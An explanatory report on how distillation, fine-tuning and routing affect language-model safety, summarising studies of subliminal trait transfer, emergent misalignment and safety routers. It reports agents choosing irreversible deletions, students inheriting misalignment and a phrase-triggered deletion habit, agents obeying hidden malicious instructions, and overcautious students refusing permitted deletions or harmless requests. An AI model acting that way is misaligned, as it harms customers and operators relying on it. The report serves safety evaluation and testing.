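When the researchers repeated the training on all the replies, the increases in unsafe answers for Gemma and Qwen were much larger than chance would explain, but the increase for Llama was not. Llama gave fewer safe answers because more of its answers were irrelevant or garbled. Two of the three students therefore became more dangerous, while Llama became less useful. The judge was slightly harsher than people were, labelling 150 of 300 sampled answers unsafe where people labelled 136. But it graded the students both before and after training, so its harshness can't account for Gemma's fourfold increase.

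Distillation may make students less safe because they copy the teacher's willingness to discuss a sensitive subject without the judgement that kept its replies safe. By a rough count, 57% of the teacher's replies were simple refusals and 33% were what Zhang and colleagues call "boundary" replies, such as a careful discussion of a controversial piece of history. The last column of the table shows the results of training on simple refusals alone. Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. The set of simple refusals was over 40% smaller than the full set, so some of the improvement may have come from training on less data.

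Giving the student more information about the teacher, such as its probabilities, does not seem to prevent the loss of safety. Zhang and colleagues could train only on o1-mini's written replies, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's probabilities. But they cite concurrent work by another team, in which students that matched a teacher's probabilities lost even more safety than students trained on its text.

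### Teaching the reasoning behind a refusal

A student might refuse more reliably if it learned the reasons for refusing. In deliberative alignment, a reasoning model receives a prompt and a written safety policy, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Developers then remove the policy and train the student on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so that the student learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

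Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teacher models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion. The training prompts, both harmful and harmless, came from the STAR-41K collection. They used a safety filter, Llama Guard 3, to remove bad examples and later to judge the students' answers to three sets of harmful requests.

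Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students. So a company can't assume that distilling from the largest available model will give it the safest small one. Small teachers clearly made students less capable. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

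The researchers also had each student answer every harmful prompt eight times. For many prompts that got an unsafe answer on a single try, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The students had evidently learned to refuse these requests but didn't do it every time. To find out where the unsafe answers came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the model it had been before the safety training, using the average difference between their next-token probabilities:

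$$\text{average difference} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_k p_{\text{after}}(k)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(k)}{p_{\text{before}}(k)}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the inner sum is the one distillation uses to compare a student with its teacher. A low value means safety training barely changed how the model continues that text. Unsafe answers had lower values than safe ones, and the researchers conclude that the unsafe answers come from the original model's behaviour, which the training did not fully replace.

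This comparison alone is weak evidence, because safety training changes refusals most, and any answer that isn't a refusal will tend to resemble the original model's. But the researchers also used similarity to choose among eight answers, picking the one for which the trained model's internal state was least similar to the original model's. This lowered attack success by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on the three tests, while picking at random made almost no difference, so similarity to the original model helps predict which answers are unsafe. The method requires eight answers for every request, and scores on two general tests fell by 8% and 11%.

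### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass on a trait through examples unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe the original experiment, in which a teacher made to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, students trained on its numbers, code or written reasoning also became misaligned, even though the researchers had filtered out references to the trait.

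The effect was strong when teacher and student began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument, which is easiest to follow for a single small step of training. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\delta$. On any text, the teacher's outputs then change by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by

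$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying this by $\delta$ shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. It moves towards the teacher on any text for which the teacher's outputs have changed at all. If the student starts as a different model, its matrix replaces one of the two $J$s, and the result can be negative. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the original argument assumes only one training step. This study and similar follow-ups matter here because real training takes many steps.

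Later experiments give conflicting results on whether traits can also pass between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, for any of the three animals tested. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model made to favour cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers about animals. A Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training.

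The largest set of comparisons suggests that sharing a starting model strengthens the transfer but isn't strictly necessary for it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teachers with a preference for a particular animal. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the typical gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every comparison student, with a typical gain of less than one point.

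When students were instead trained to match the teacher's probabilities, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of them, the student picked up the preference more strongly than it did from a teacher made from its own starting model. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and a preference for bears is not a safety fault. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on different model families for protection, especially for developers with access to a teacher's probabilities.

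### From animal preferences to refusals

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher model's loss of safety passes to its student. They made teachers from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by weakening each model's tendency to refuse by different amounts. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on each teacher's answers to harmless prompts. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests, leaving out the mildest weakening, which barely changed the teachers.

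| Weakening of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

To compare the two families, the researchers divided the student's increase by the teacher's. At the strongest setting, this gives (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had almost entirely stopped refusing, while the Qwen student got worse along with its teacher. With 100 requests, the individual percentages are imprecise (the 25% could be from about 18% to 34%), but the difference between the two patterns is large.

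The content of the training examples also affects how much of a teacher's misalignment the student picks up. Askin and colleagues misaligned several copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which then gave misaligned answers to 83% of test prompts on average, compared with 7% for the original. The rate was 58% for students trained on these teachers' filtered answers to a broad set of harmless prompts, but 26% when the prompts were maths problems, although there were six times as many of them. Maths leaves little room for bad advice, so a student may learn less from it about how its teacher behaves elsewhere.

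The training method also mattered. Misalignment reached 72% in students that matched the teacher's full probabilities on the broad prompts. It still reached 67% in another version, where the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. That version produced no teacher text to inspect, so a developer could only have found the problem by testing one of the models.

### Habits that refusal tests can miss

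An agent can do damage without receiving a harmful request. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, until it preferred deletion. They had the teacher write 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. They threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or matched a list of 25 word patterns, such as "remove" and "wipe", and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, on the rest. They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service. It could delete the account or take a reversible step, such as suspending it.

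The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from the format of the teacher's plans, which were very short and went straight to an action. A student trained on a harmless teacher's plans in the same format chose destruction in 6.9% of trials. The researchers therefore also ran the models in an environment that carried out their commands and let them investigate first. There, the biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the harmless teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

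Dang and colleagues conclude that "Explicit data sanitation is therefore insufficient as a defense", and their results support this for the filters they tried. A language model that checked the plans left by the word filter removed one of 1,200, and students trained on the rest chose destruction at least as often as before. The filter may itself have conveyed information about the teacher's bias, because that bias affected which tasks survived. That can't be the full explanation, since the preference also passed to larger students for which the filter removed little.

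The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. Three students trained by the same recipe chose destruction in 60%, 9% and 38% of trials. Three Qwen students averaged 25.5%, against 16.2% for the original Qwen, and one of the three was safer than the original. On a more realistic set of command-line tasks, with a different unsafe habit, the student showed the habit in two of 26 tasks, which the researchers accept could be noise. Students nearly always obeyed explicit prohibitions, so a company can reduce this risk by stating in the instructions what an agent must not delete.

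In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) found that a teacher's attitude to harm can pass to students built on other models. They made two teachers from Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one more careful to avoid it. Both answered the same science and maths questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. The students then had to choose, as agents, between advancing a business objective and avoiding a stated risk to people.

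Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 59% of cases after learning from the careful teacher and in 31% after learning from the other teacher. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%. But two standard tests of harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students, so a company that tested only for refusals would have missed the change.

Cleaning the examples helped only partly in this study too. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions. When Tang and Yen left those positions out of training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23 to 10 percentage points, and the gap for Qwen fell from 28 to 20. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite students barely differed.

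### Traits that did not transfer, and safety that did

In July 2026, the AI company CTGT tested whether a student would inherit Chinese political censorship. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, by CTGT's founder (posting as cgorlla), describes how the company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance tasks to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. CTGT then asked 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political questions, the teacher's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese subjects. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

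This is a useful counterexample because the task and models resemble what a company might use, but it is narrow. CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not test general safety behaviour, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A reader who replied to the founder's post quoted the company's write-up as listing only 220 training prompts. CTGT sells distilled models, so it benefits if customers worry less about inherited traits, but it has published its test questions and code for others to check.

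Tang and Yen also used different models and unrelated questions, but found that the trait did transfer. Either of two differences could explain this. They used far more examples, and an attitude to risk may affect the wording of a reasoned answer more than a political taboo affects a finance calculation. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports another negative result on the same political subject, in which a Qwen model trained to identify as Claude did not take on Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China.

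Good behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher on ordinary prompts, and all three training methods restored the students to nearly their original level of safety. This worked better than the reverse, since misaligned teachers never made students quite as bad as themselves. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made safe behaviour easier to restore than to remove.

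However, safer students can become too cautious. In Tang and Yen's study, the careful teacher's students avoided more harm after training but also refused more actions that posed no risk to people. Dang and colleagues trained a student with a teacher that preferred reversible actions, and the student avoided deletion in 83% of tasks that required it. An insurer using such an agent might find that it had not erased records a customer asked to have deleted.

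### Ordinary fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning can change safety behaviour without a teacher model. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To study how this spreads, Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers in one of three subjects (medicine, finance or sport) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). The misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A company that fine-tunes a model to advise customers about insurance should therefore test its advice on other subjects too. Further training on good examples, from almost any subject and task, cut misaligned answers to nearly zero.

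Harmless fine-tuning often does much less damage. When Konig and colleagues trained students on answers from teachers they had not weakened, attacks succeeded 2% of the time on Llama and 6% on Qwen, close to the teachers' 1% and 4%. But earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can weaken refusals.

Tang and Yen fine-tuned four of their distilled students on safety examples, but all four became far less safe. For one Qwen student, attack success on harmful requests rose from 21% to 60%, and the share of cases in which it avoided harm fell from 46% to 3%. A different method, training on pairs of better and worse answers, improved both measures in all four students.

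These experiments provide much less evidence about compression, because none compares the same model before and after compression alone. Konig and colleagues did store their students' parameters at reduced precision (four bits each) during training, and the students of safe teachers still refused nearly all harmful requests. That suggests this kind of compression needn't destroy refusals, but it provides no evidence about pruning or more extreme reductions in precision. Compressing a model changes its parameters, so the original's test results are only indirect evidence about the compressed version.

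### Narrow data, forgetting and limited capacity

The best-supported explanation for why students lose safety is that their training data are too narrow or send the wrong signal. When Zhang and colleagues changed the data, two of three students ended up safer than they started. The emergent misalignment experiments also show that a few thousand examples of one kind can change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of those examples.

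A second possible cause is forgetting, in which a neural network that trains on a new task loses abilities it had before. Zhang and colleagues consider this the most important cause of their students' decline. Their evidence is a school maths test, on which Llama's score fell from 70% to 63% and Gemma's from 61% to 53%. However, maths scores were about as low after training on simple refusals alone, when Llama had become much safer, so the loss of maths ability and the loss of refusals don't go together in these data. Dang and colleagues' students learned to prefer deletion while their maths scores stayed about the same. Forgetting may still affect safety training in particular, but a fall in maths scores is poor evidence for it.

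Model family seems to matter more than size in how much safety a student loses. A small network may not have room for the teacher's judgement as well as its skills, and the two-billion-parameter Gemma, the smallest student trained on o1-mini's replies, did show the largest decline in safety. But when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger models, attack success rose by 8 percentage points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama and 7 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, larger increases than for the smaller Llama and Qwen. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) call the gap between teacher and student the most fundamental cause of failed distillation, but they measured maths, knowledge and instruction following, not safety.

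### What laboratory students show about commercial models

Most of the alarming results come from teachers that researchers deliberately damaged. A provider normally distils from a model with extensive safety training, then gives the small model its own safety training. Based on the evidence from safe teachers, the small model would probably learn mostly safe behaviour, unless the training examples suited it as poorly as o1-mini's replies suited Gemma.

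Tang and Yen's work suggests how much the provider's later safety training can repair. They used the more successful method, training on pairs of answers, on the Qwen student that had learned from the harm-accepting teacher. Its attack success on harmful requests fell from 21% to 4%. It avoided harm as an agent in 39% of cases, up from 31%, but a student of the unmodified teacher reached 52% after the same training. Later safety training may therefore fix the faults that refusal tests detect but only part of the weaker harm avoidance, which is less visible. Providers use much more safety training than this, so the remaining gap in a commercial model could be smaller.

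In a newer commercial practice, specialised teachers score a student's text. According to Hugging Face, these teachers are usually versions of the student's own starting model, which makes transfer easier. When students train on a teacher's text, subliminal learning is strongest if the two share a starting model, and Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can pass through scoring alone. If one specialised teacher developed a fault, the combined model could inherit it, though none of these studies shows that this has happened in a commercial model.

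Experiments on laboratory student models can therefore show which failures are possible and which checks miss them, but not how often commercial small models fail. The 35.5% from the deletion experiment, for example, can't be applied to Claude Haiku 4.5. The insurer's own claim classifier is more like the laboratory models, because it learned from thousands of narrow examples, received no safety training afterwards, and depends on the insurer alone for testing.

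### Re-testing each derivative model

The strongest reason to test each derivative model is that results from one model poorly predicted results from closely related ones. Training on the same o1-mini replies had little effect on the success rate of attacks on Llama but quadrupled it for Gemma. Students made by the same recipe chose destruction between 9% and 60% of the time. A company could not have predicted these results just from knowing that the teacher was safe, that the examples looked harmless or that last month's version passed. It needs to test the exact version it will use, and retest it after each round of distillation, fine-tuning or compression. Running the same tests on the original model will show what the change did.

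One answer per test prompt isn't enough to test a student model's safety, because students often refuse a request on one try and comply on another. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 20% of the time, one try will miss the problem 80% of the time, but eight tries will miss it only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

The tests should also fit the work each model does. The insurer's classifier can only return a label, so sending it harmful requests would reveal little. After each retraining, staff could give it old claims with known answers and check whether it mislabels more burst pipes as gradual leaks than before. An agent that can close accounts should be tested on ambiguous cases like those Dang and colleagues used, and a model that writes to customers should be tested on harmful requests in every language those customers use.

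Tests on this scale are cheap, though cost is a reasonable concern for a company with dozens of small models. Dang and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, including all the training, takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Writing good test cases and reading the failures would probably take a company longer than running the models.

A more serious objection is that a test can only find faults that its prompts bring out. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things mainly when a certain phrase appeared. Its students did not inherit the habit, but the teacher had learned it only weakly. If a student did inherit such a habit, a test without the phrase could miss it, and the company would have to rely on its filters and logs to catch the first deletion.

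## Experiments on routers: cost, quality and harm

A company that has tested each of its models still has to decide which one answers each request, and a router may make that decision thousands of times a day. Researchers have often measured how the decision affects price and quality, but they have studied its effect on harm much less. The most detailed study of harm suggests that a safety router adds little protection when people make new kinds of harmful requests.

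### How a router predicts and picks

A router has to choose before any model has answered, so it relies on predictions. To build one, a developer sends practice requests to every model in the pool (the set of models the router can choose from), scores the answers, and trains a small program to predict those scores from the text of a request. For each new request $x$, the router gives every model $m$ a score and picks the highest:

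$$\text{score}(m,x) = \hat{Q}(m,x) - a\,\hat{C}(m,x) - b\,\hat{H}(m,x)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the predicted quality of the model's answer, $\hat{C}$ its predicted cost and $\hat{H}$ the predicted probability that the answer will be harmful. The company sets the weights $a$ and $b$. When $b$ is zero, the formula makes the same choices as the earlier rule that balanced quality against cost with λ. A pure safety router ignores quality and cost, and picks the model with the lowest $\hat{H}$.

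In the earlier example, the frontier model had expected quality 0.9 and cost 0.6, and the small model had 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose their chances of a harmful answer are 3% and 10%. With $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0, the frontier model scores 0.60 and the small model 0.75, so the small model gets the request. Raising $b$ to 3 lowers the scores to 0.51 and 0.45, so the frontier model gets it instead. The router needs accurate predictions to choose well, and harm may be harder to predict than cost.

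### Benchmarks of cost and accuracy

Companies usually report savings, such as the 51% that Lo calculated for one LiteLLM customer, without a measure of how good the cheaper answers were. Router benchmarks measure answer quality using questions with known answers.

Early research on saving money mostly covered routing between a small model and a larger one, according to *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). FrugalGPT was a cascade that tried small models before large ones, and RouteLLM learned to route from data on which answers people preferred. Teams tested their routers on different models and questions, so their results were hard to compare. To make comparison easier, *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shared collection of more than 405,000 recorded results from language models.

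The newer benchmark by Li and colleagues covers 33 models, 21 sets of questions and ten routers. In the cost experiments, routers chose among 13 large models from eight providers, and the researchers compared each router with GPT-5, the most accurate single model in the pool. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. The 4% is relative, so if GPT-5 had answered 60% of questions correctly, the best router would have answered about 62%. Each figure comes from whichever router setting turned out best, and a company would have to find that setting in advance.

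Several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate. It chose from the company's own list of models, which users couldn't change at the time, so the result reflects that list as well as the routing. The benchmark dates from January 2026, and OpenRouter's current router may do better.

In another part of the benchmark, routers chose among 20 small models. Four leading methods performed about equally well, and their accuracy was close to that of a simple rule that gives each set of questions to the model that did best on it. Most of the benefit of routing may therefore come from recognising broad types of work, such as maths or code. A company that already knows which application a request comes from could get much of that benefit from a fixed list that assigns a model to each task. This would help oversight, because staff would know which model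 to test for each task.

The routers were much weaker on questions that few models could answer. On the 12% of test questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model only about a quarter of the time. Picking at random would succeed at most 15% of the time.

### Routing within a conversation

These benchmarks mostly treat each request separately, so they don't test whether a router can handle follow-up questions like the one about food after COVID symptoms. Xue and colleagues point out that giving the router the whole conversation doesn't fully solve the problem. A long piece of code from an earlier turn, for example, can outweigh a short question on another subject. Selecting the most similar earlier messages doesn't always work either, because a follow-up may share no words with the message it depends on. Their router instead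 learns how much of the conversation to use for each new message.

Like AT&T's router, it also takes account of the lower price of cached text. It does so by estimating how much of the conversation each model has stored, which can differ when several models have answered. The estimated cost of the next answer is therefore:

$$\hat{C} = p\,(L - L_{\text{cached}}) + p_{\text{cached}}\,L_{\text{cached}} + g\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

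$L$ is the length of the conversation in tokens, $L_{\text{cached}}$ is the number of those tokens the model has stored, and $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the expected length of the answer in tokens. The prices per token are $p$ for new text, $p_{\text{cached}}$ for stored text and $g$ for the answer.

Suppose a conversation has reached 10,000 tokens. One model costs $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million stored tokens, and it has already stored 9,000 tokens of the conversation. A cheaper model costs $1 and $0.10, but it has stored only 2,000 tokens because it answered only the first turn. Reading the whole conversation costs 0.57 cents with the first model and 0.82 cents with the second, even though the second model's list prices are a third of the first's.

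On recorded conversations, with five models to choose from, this router matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% lower cost than the best competing router. Because this compares one router with another, it doesn't show how much a company would save by starting to use a router.

The method also complicates testing. If the choice depends on which models answered earlier turns, the same question can go to different models in two conversations. Staff who test an application one question at a time won't find out which model would answer the same question on the tenth turn of a conversation. They need to test whole conversations and record which model answers each turn.

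Makers of gateway software have run into similar problems. LiteLLM's documentation page *Auto router context and benchmarks* gives the example of a user who asks for a plan to redesign a component and then writes "Yes, go ahead". A classifier that processes only the second message may rate it as simple, although it authorises substantial work. LiteLLM now lets its classifier use earlier turns if the classifier is a language model. TrueFoundry's gateway lets later turns move a conversation to a stronger model but never back to a weaker one. That would keep the redesign on a stronger model if the first message had sent it there, but would not help if every message looked easy on its own.

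### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, added a router to its AI gateway in September 2026. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that rates each request's complexity and a router that then weighs the expected quality of each model's answer against its token cost. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own test, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

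Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. If Opus costs 50 cents a task, 100 tasks cost $50 with Opus and about $17 with the router. The company saves about $33 but gets ten more failures, so it saves money overall only if each extra failure costs less than about $3.30. A bad draft that an employee can quickly redo might cost less than that, but a wrongly refused insurance claim would cost more. A company should also compare the router with a single mid-priced model, which might have a similar success rate at a similar price.

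The stakes score is the part most relevant to safety, because it could send a simple but consequential request to a stronger model. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how stakes are carried through a long agent session. An agent working on the burst-pipe claim might open the policy, copy a date, fill in a template and then send the letter. Each step looks routine, and the consequence for the customer is clear only from the task as a whole. If the router scores each request with little of the session attached, the final step could go to the cheapest model. An application that has already identified the task as a refusal could avoid this by attaching a fixed label to every request in it, so the router doesn't have to reassess the stakes.

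### Routing requests to the safest model

A stakes score can send important work to a stronger model, but a stronger model isn't always a safer one. A safety router predicts harm directly. (Some providers also move a request to another model when a safety filter flags it, but such a filter judges the request without comparing how several models would answer.)

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested whether safety routing reduces harm. It used published results from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests in which 44 models each answered the same 393 requests for harmful behaviour, in seven categories. Two other language models judged the answers, and Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either judge did. From these records they could calculate, without rerunning any of the models, what a router would have achieved.

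The records suggest that safety routing could reduce harm, but results from the full pool of 44 models probably overstate how much. The average model gave harmful answers to 33.6% of the requests and the safest to 3.3%. For every request, at least one model gave a harmless answer, so a router with perfect predictions would have avoided harm entirely. However, with 44 models, at least one is likely to refuse almost any request. Pools of two models, drawn at random, give a more realistic estimate. Always using the safer model in each pair gave harmful answers to 21.6% of requests on average, and perfect routing would have reduced that to 15.7%.

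The actual router predicted harm from the words and word pairs in each request. Bhatti and Vaddina divided the categories into five groups, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. Each test therefore used kinds of harmful request that were missing from the router's training data.

### Choosing the comparison model with hindsight

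A safety router is worth having only if it does better than always using one good model. The result depends on how researchers choose that model. Li and colleagues, for example, compared routers with the model that turned out to be most accurate across all the questions. A company can't choose that way, because it has to pick a model before its customers send their requests. The comparison can therefore understate how much a router would help a company.

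Bhatti and Vaddina compared their router with two single models, one chosen using the test results and the other using the training data. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers.

| Models in the pool | Single model chosen with hindsight | Single model chosen beforehand | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
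| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With two models, the router was 3.6 points worse than the model chosen with hindsight but 0.7 points better than the one chosen beforehand. With 44 models, it was 8.2 points worse than the hindsight choice and 3.1 points better than the advance choice. Evaluators could therefore call the same router a failure or a modest success, depending only on which model they compare it with.

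Even the safest of the 44 models gave harmful answers to 3.3% of all requests. Choosing with hindsight still gave a rate of 0.0% because the researchers could pick a different model for each of the five tests, and in every test at least one model gave no harmful answers. When they allowed only one hindsight choice for the whole set of requests, as Li and colleagues do, the gap between choosing with hindsight and choosing beforehand was smaller, at 2.2 to 8.4 points.

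When Bhatti and Vaddina instead divided the requests at random, so that the same categories could appear in both training and testing, the advantage of choosing a model with hindsight fell to between 0.3 and 3.0 points. The router now did better than even the model chosen with hindsight, by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 points depending on the size of the pool.

The router's predictions were also much better on familiar categories. Given two requests, one that a model answered harmfully and one that it answered safely, the router rated the first as riskier for that model about 86% of the time with random division and 65% with new categories. Guessing would give 50%. A safety router can therefore reduce harm when future requests resemble its training data, but it is much less useful against unfamiliar kinds of misuse, where a company might most want its help.

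### Harm on diverted requests

The difference between a router and a single model comes entirely from the requests that the router sends elsewhere. On every other request, the same model answers either way and the amount of harm is the same. This gives an exact identity:

$$\text{excess harm} = \text{share of requests diverted} \times \text{average extra harm on those requests}$$

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests and its router diverts 100 of them from the usual model to other models. The usual model would have answered 8 of those 100 harmfully, and the other models answer 11 harmfully. Multiplying the share diverted (10%) by the extra harm (3 percentage points) gives an excess of 0.3 percentage points, or three more harmful answers among the 1,000. If the other models had answered only 4 of the 100 harmfully, the excess would have been −0.4 percentage points, or four fewer harmful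 answers. The remaining 900 requests add nothing to the excess because the usual model still answers them.

The 44-model result in the table follows the same pattern. In three of the five tests, the router sent every request to the model chosen beforehand, so it made no difference. In the other two it diverted every request, and harm was 7.7 points lower on average. Averaged over all five tests, that is a reduction of about 3.1 points, which is the whole difference between 11.3% and 8.2%. An average across many tests can hide the fact that the router made no difference in most of them.

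The identity lets an evaluator separate how often a router diverts requests from how much worse it does on them. Two routers might each add 0.3% to harm, one by diverting 1% of requests and doing much worse on them, the other by diverting 30% and doing slightly worse. The company might fix the first router by finding the few requests that go wrong. To fix the second, it would need better predictions, or it could switch the router off.

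In a separate analysis of pools of three models, diverting requests increased harm most on requests that most models had already answered harmfully. Harm on diverted requests was 0.7 points higher than with the single model chosen beforehand when fewer than 15% of models had answered the request harmfully, and 33 points higher when 50% to 70% had. The increase is partly explained by dangerous requests leaving more room for harm, but the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

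### When the router settles on one model

The router made no difference in most tests because it had effectively stopped routing. Bhatti and Vaddina allowed it to combine its prediction for each request with each model's average:

$$\text{risk}(m,x) = w\,\hat{H}(m,x) + (1-w)\,\bar{H}(m)$$

$\hat{H}(m,x)$ is the predicted probability that model $m$ will answer request $x$ harmfully, and $\bar{H}(m)$ is the average of those predictions across requests. The router picks the model with the lowest risk. If $w$ is 1, it uses only the prediction for the individual request. If $w$ is 0, it uses only the average, so the same model answers every request. The researchers chose $w$ by testing different values within the training data, and in almost every case the best value was 0.

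In pools of two to five models, the router sent every request to the model chosen beforehand in roughly 80% to 90% of tests, so the median difference in harm between the router and that model was zero. In nearly all the other tests, the router sent every request to a different single model. Its average gains in the table therefore come mainly from choosing one model by average predicted harm instead of by the harm seen in the training data. A company could make that choice once and then do without the router.

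Better predictions might change this. The researchers replaced the word counts with embedding models, which turn text into numbers that represent its meaning. The largest, with eight billion parameters, raised the accuracy measure from 65% to 69%. The researchers estimate that a router relying fully on its predictions would need 68% to match the model chosen beforehand in the 44-model pool, and 79% in a two-model pool. The largest embedding model was just above the 68% threshold but well below the 79% one, which is probably more relevant because companies are more likely to have two or three models than 44.

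### One well-chosen model as the alternative

These results suggest that one well-chosen model can be about as safe as a safety router, at least when harmful requests are of a new kind. A single model is also easier to oversee, because staff have only one model to test and know which model answered. The evidence is weaker for companies that keep receiving similar harmful requests, because the router did better on those.

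The lowest-harm model among the 44 refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, so choosing a model only for low harm can lead to more unnecessary refusals. A test that counts only harmful answers would not detect this, and would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. If an insurer chose its model this way, the model might refuse to discuss a customer's oxygen machine because the question sounded medical. Companies therefore need to test for both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals before they choose a model.

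Using one frontier model for everything would also give up the savings that lead companies to use routers. As a compromise, a company could exclude any model that fails its safety tests and let the router choose among the rest based on cost and quality. Safety would then depend mainly on which models the company allowed, and much less on predictions about each request. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it fits the finding that differences in average harm between models were much larger than the reduction in harm the router could achieve by choosing a model for each request.

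Tests of agents also suggest that a safety router would do little to reduce harm. Bhatti and Vaddina examined records from AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Even a perfect router that chose the model before the agent started work would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points. One reason is that the best model in the records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed in only 0.2% of cases. This is good evidence that a router is unnecessary when one model is clearly safest, but it provides little information about models with different weaknesses.

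The same records were also used to test cascades that sent requests with high predicted risk to a safer model and the rest to a cheap one. Thirteen cascades caused less harm than the alternatives at the same planned budget while completing at least 70% of the agents' tasks. In 12 of the 13, the advantage came from the cheap model, and sending risky requests to the safer model didn't reduce harm. A company that uses a cascade should therefore check how well its cheap model would do alone.

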